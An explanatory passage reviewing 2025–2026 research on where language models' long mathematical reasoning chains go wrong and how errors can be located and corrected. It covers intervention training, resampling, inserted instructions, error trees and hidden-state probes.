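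The researchers collected about 4,500 hard problems and kept the 1,076 on which a replacement step had led to at least one right answer. They trained the model to write the correct part of its old chain and then the replacement step, but not what followed it. In a comparison, including the continuation almost halved the number of problems solved, apparently because it made the model's later attempts less varied. They then trained the model with 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning.

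The model's score on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose from 11.68% to 25.62%, a gain of about 14 points. But reinforcement learning alone reached 23.46%, so the replacement steps added only about two points. The researchers used 40 problems they had picked by hand because the answers were easy to check.

Across all the tests, *InT* gives an average of 33.72 with the replacement steps and 28.26 with reinforcement learning alone. These averages include the score on the training problems. Without that score, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0.

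Training on whole reference solutions worked much worse than Intervention Training. After reinforcement learning, the model trained this way scored 11.56% on IMO-AnswerBench, no better than the original model. The researchers think the reference solutions were too unlike the model's own writing. In Intervention Training, replacement steps are typically under 200 tokens, in chains of nearly 7,000, so most of the training text is the model's own.

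The paper also gives an example in which training may have improved self-correction. On a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist, both the original and the trained model began with a wrong formula. After getting an unexpected result for n = 3, the trained model corrected the formula.

### When another attempt is enough

A model can sometimes recover from a wrong step without being given a replacement. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AMC and AIME competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked each paragraph that introduced an error and prevented a right answer. The model then generated several continuations from the last valid paragraph. In more than 20% of the failed chains, at least one continuation reached the right answer without any hint.

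The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference from *InT*, which excluded every problem that the model had solved even once in 128 attempts. This filter removes most failures that were due to chance. Zhu and colleagues don't report using one.

The 20% also depends on how many continuations the model had, which they don't report. If each one had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 8% of the time with four continuations, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. They also don't report how often the model solved the same problems from scratch, so the correct beginning of the chain may not have helped.

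The correction system GUARD intervenes at paragraph breaks where the model is unusually uncertain about the next word. It generates three short continuations: an ordinary one, one that begins with "Wait," and one that begins with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the least uncertainty. Near the length limit, it also ends the model's thinking as soon as the model writes "Wait".

GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without its rule for ending the thinking, accuracy was 53.0%. Choosing between continuations therefore added less than two points by itself, and much of the gain depended on the model finishing in time.

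Length limits also complicate the results of Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*. They cut Qwen3-4B's failed reasoning chains at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 continuations from each point. In their examples, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low.

Their correction system keeps the beginning of a suspect reasoning chain and adds a user message, "Resolve this concisely." It raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six mathematics tests. Inserting an instruction into the model's own text didn't reliably help, which agrees with Tsui's finding that models respond differently to their own text than to a user's.

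But the new ending had to fit within the original length limit, so a later cut left less room to finish. Many of the failed chains may also have been unfinished rather than wrong. Qwen3-8B scored only 35.8% on AIME 2024 in this study, while *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.0% with a limit of 16,000 tokens. An instruction to be concise would help a model that had run out of room, even if it hadn't made an error.

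### Where first errors fall in long chains

The studies' findings seem to conflict on where long chains go wrong. *InT* reports that more than 60% of first errors came after step 50, while Zhu and colleagues found that more than 85% of failure onsets came in the first 30% of the chain.

Both can be true, because one figure counts steps and the other gives a share of the chain. In a chain of 300 steps, an error in step 60 comes after step 50 but within the first 20%. Zhu and colleagues found that failed chains were much longer than successful ones, mostly because the model kept building on its mistake. The more steps the model adds after a mistake, the lower the percentage at which that mistake appears.

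The definitions differ too. *InT* counts one error per chain. A failure onset is any change from a valid paragraph to an invalid one, so a chain can have several. An error in the opening paragraph is never an onset, because no valid paragraph comes before it. Still, 43.5% of the failed chains had exactly one invalid paragraph, so the two counts should be close for many chains.

Other studies find errors at the very start. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 32.9% of a model's failures contained a false equation that could be located, and in 51.6% of those it was the first step. The paper concludes that at most

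0.329 × (1 − 0.516) ≈ 16%

of failures have a correct beginning that a repair could keep. This is probably too low. The solver who halved the whole ticket bill wrote no false equation, but the first step of that chain was correct and could have been kept.

In *seqBench* (2025), a benchmark with adjustable difficulty, first errors tended to come earlier when a problem needed more steps or contained more distracting facts.

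An early error does not necessarily decide the result, either. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classifies 89% of 484 failures by four models as "thinking traps", in which the model makes an early mistake and then builds a consistent but wrong argument on it. The share ranged from 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. These percentages cover only failed chains, so measuring how often models recover from early mistakes would also require counting the mistakes in chains that reached the correct answer.

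### Correcting a cause or its consequences

To study how errors lead to further errors, Jiang and colleagues link each error in a chain to the earlier error that most directly caused it. An error without such a cause is a root, and a root and its consequences form a tree. A chain can contain several trees, so they call the whole structure a "forest of errors". They use a language model to identify the links, and its output matched the consensus of four experts on 94% of 500 error pairs.

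In one experiment, the researchers corrected a consequence but left its cause in the chain. In 84% of cases, the model soon made another error with the same cause. In the ticket problem, for example, a solver who changes the $40 total to $42 but leaves 3 × 6 = 16 in place will go wrong again if a later question asks what the children paid.

In another experiment, they waited until a small tree had formed, then made two copies of the model's state. They corrected the root in one copy and let both continue. The trees with corrected roots had 42% as many errors as the uncorrected trees and were 51% as deep.

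These results support correcting the root first, but they measure the number of errors, not right answers. The correction can also supply the right content, as a replacement step does in *InT*, so the benefit doesn't come only from removing the error. Correcting one root may also leave many others. Qwen3-8B's first solutions to AIME 2025 problems contained 6.9 trees on average, with about seven errors in each. Many of these errors must have been harmless or later corrected, because the model got 61.1% of the problems right.

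An early error may also become harder for a model to correct as its chain continues. Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B about early errors at different points in its chain. When told during its first solution, the model truly corrected 67.1% of them. In most other cases, it changed the wording but kept the wrong reasoning. When told after it had moved on to alternative solutions, it truly corrected only about 5%.

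### An unlucky choice or a missing ability

The solver who halved the whole ticket bill might halve only the children's fares on a second try, which would mean the first attempt was an unlucky choice. A solver who halves the whole bill every time cannot set up the problem. Both make the same type of error, but only the unlucky solver is likely to benefit from another attempt.

Researchers can distinguish the two by resampling. They would have the model continue many times from three points, with the same length limit for each continuation and no hints.

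| From the problem alone | From just before the error | From just after the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often right | Often right | Rarely right | An unlucky choice at this step |
| Often right | Often right | Often right | An error that the model can usually recover from |
| Often right | Rarely right | Rarely right | The chain went wrong before the marked step |
| Rarely right | Often right | Rarely right | An unlucky choice after an unusually good start |
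| Rarely right | Rarely right | Rarely right | A missing ability |

In the last case, inserting the right step further tests what the model lacks. If the model then often succeeds, that step was what it lacked. If it still fails, it probably lacks something else as well. The 334 problems in *InT* mostly fit this case, and inserting the right step helped with about a quarter of them.

The test needs many continuations because a model with a 5% chance of success will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. After 128 failures, a success rate above about 2.3% is unlikely, but a lower one is still possible. "Missing" therefore means that success is too rare to be useful, though it may still be possible.

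Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, applied a similar test to failed chains by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They sampled 8 to 16 continuations from the problem itself and from points throughout the chain. If V(t) is the success rate from step t, the best rate still ahead is

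V\*(t) = max V(t′), over all t′ ≥ t

They use the maximum because a few continuations can all fail by chance even when the model can still succeed. They call the failure a capability gap if V\* is at most 10% from the start, and a near miss if V\* stays above 10% to the end. Otherwise, the decisive step is where V\* first falls to 10% or below.

Capability gaps were the most common kind of failure for both models, and fewer than half of the failed chains were recoverable even from the start. Trying again would have been a poor way to correct most of these failures.

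The decisive step usually came late in the chain, but the first error may have come earlier, because a model can make a mistake and still have a fair chance of noticing it for some time. V\* was usually already low just before the decisive step, so in many chains that step only completed a decline. In some chains, however, the rate stayed above 25% until that step.

Sampling this many continuations takes a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tried to get the same information by training small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right rated 81% of chains with a decisive wrong step as probably correct, compared with 47% of near misses. No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the chain's length alone.
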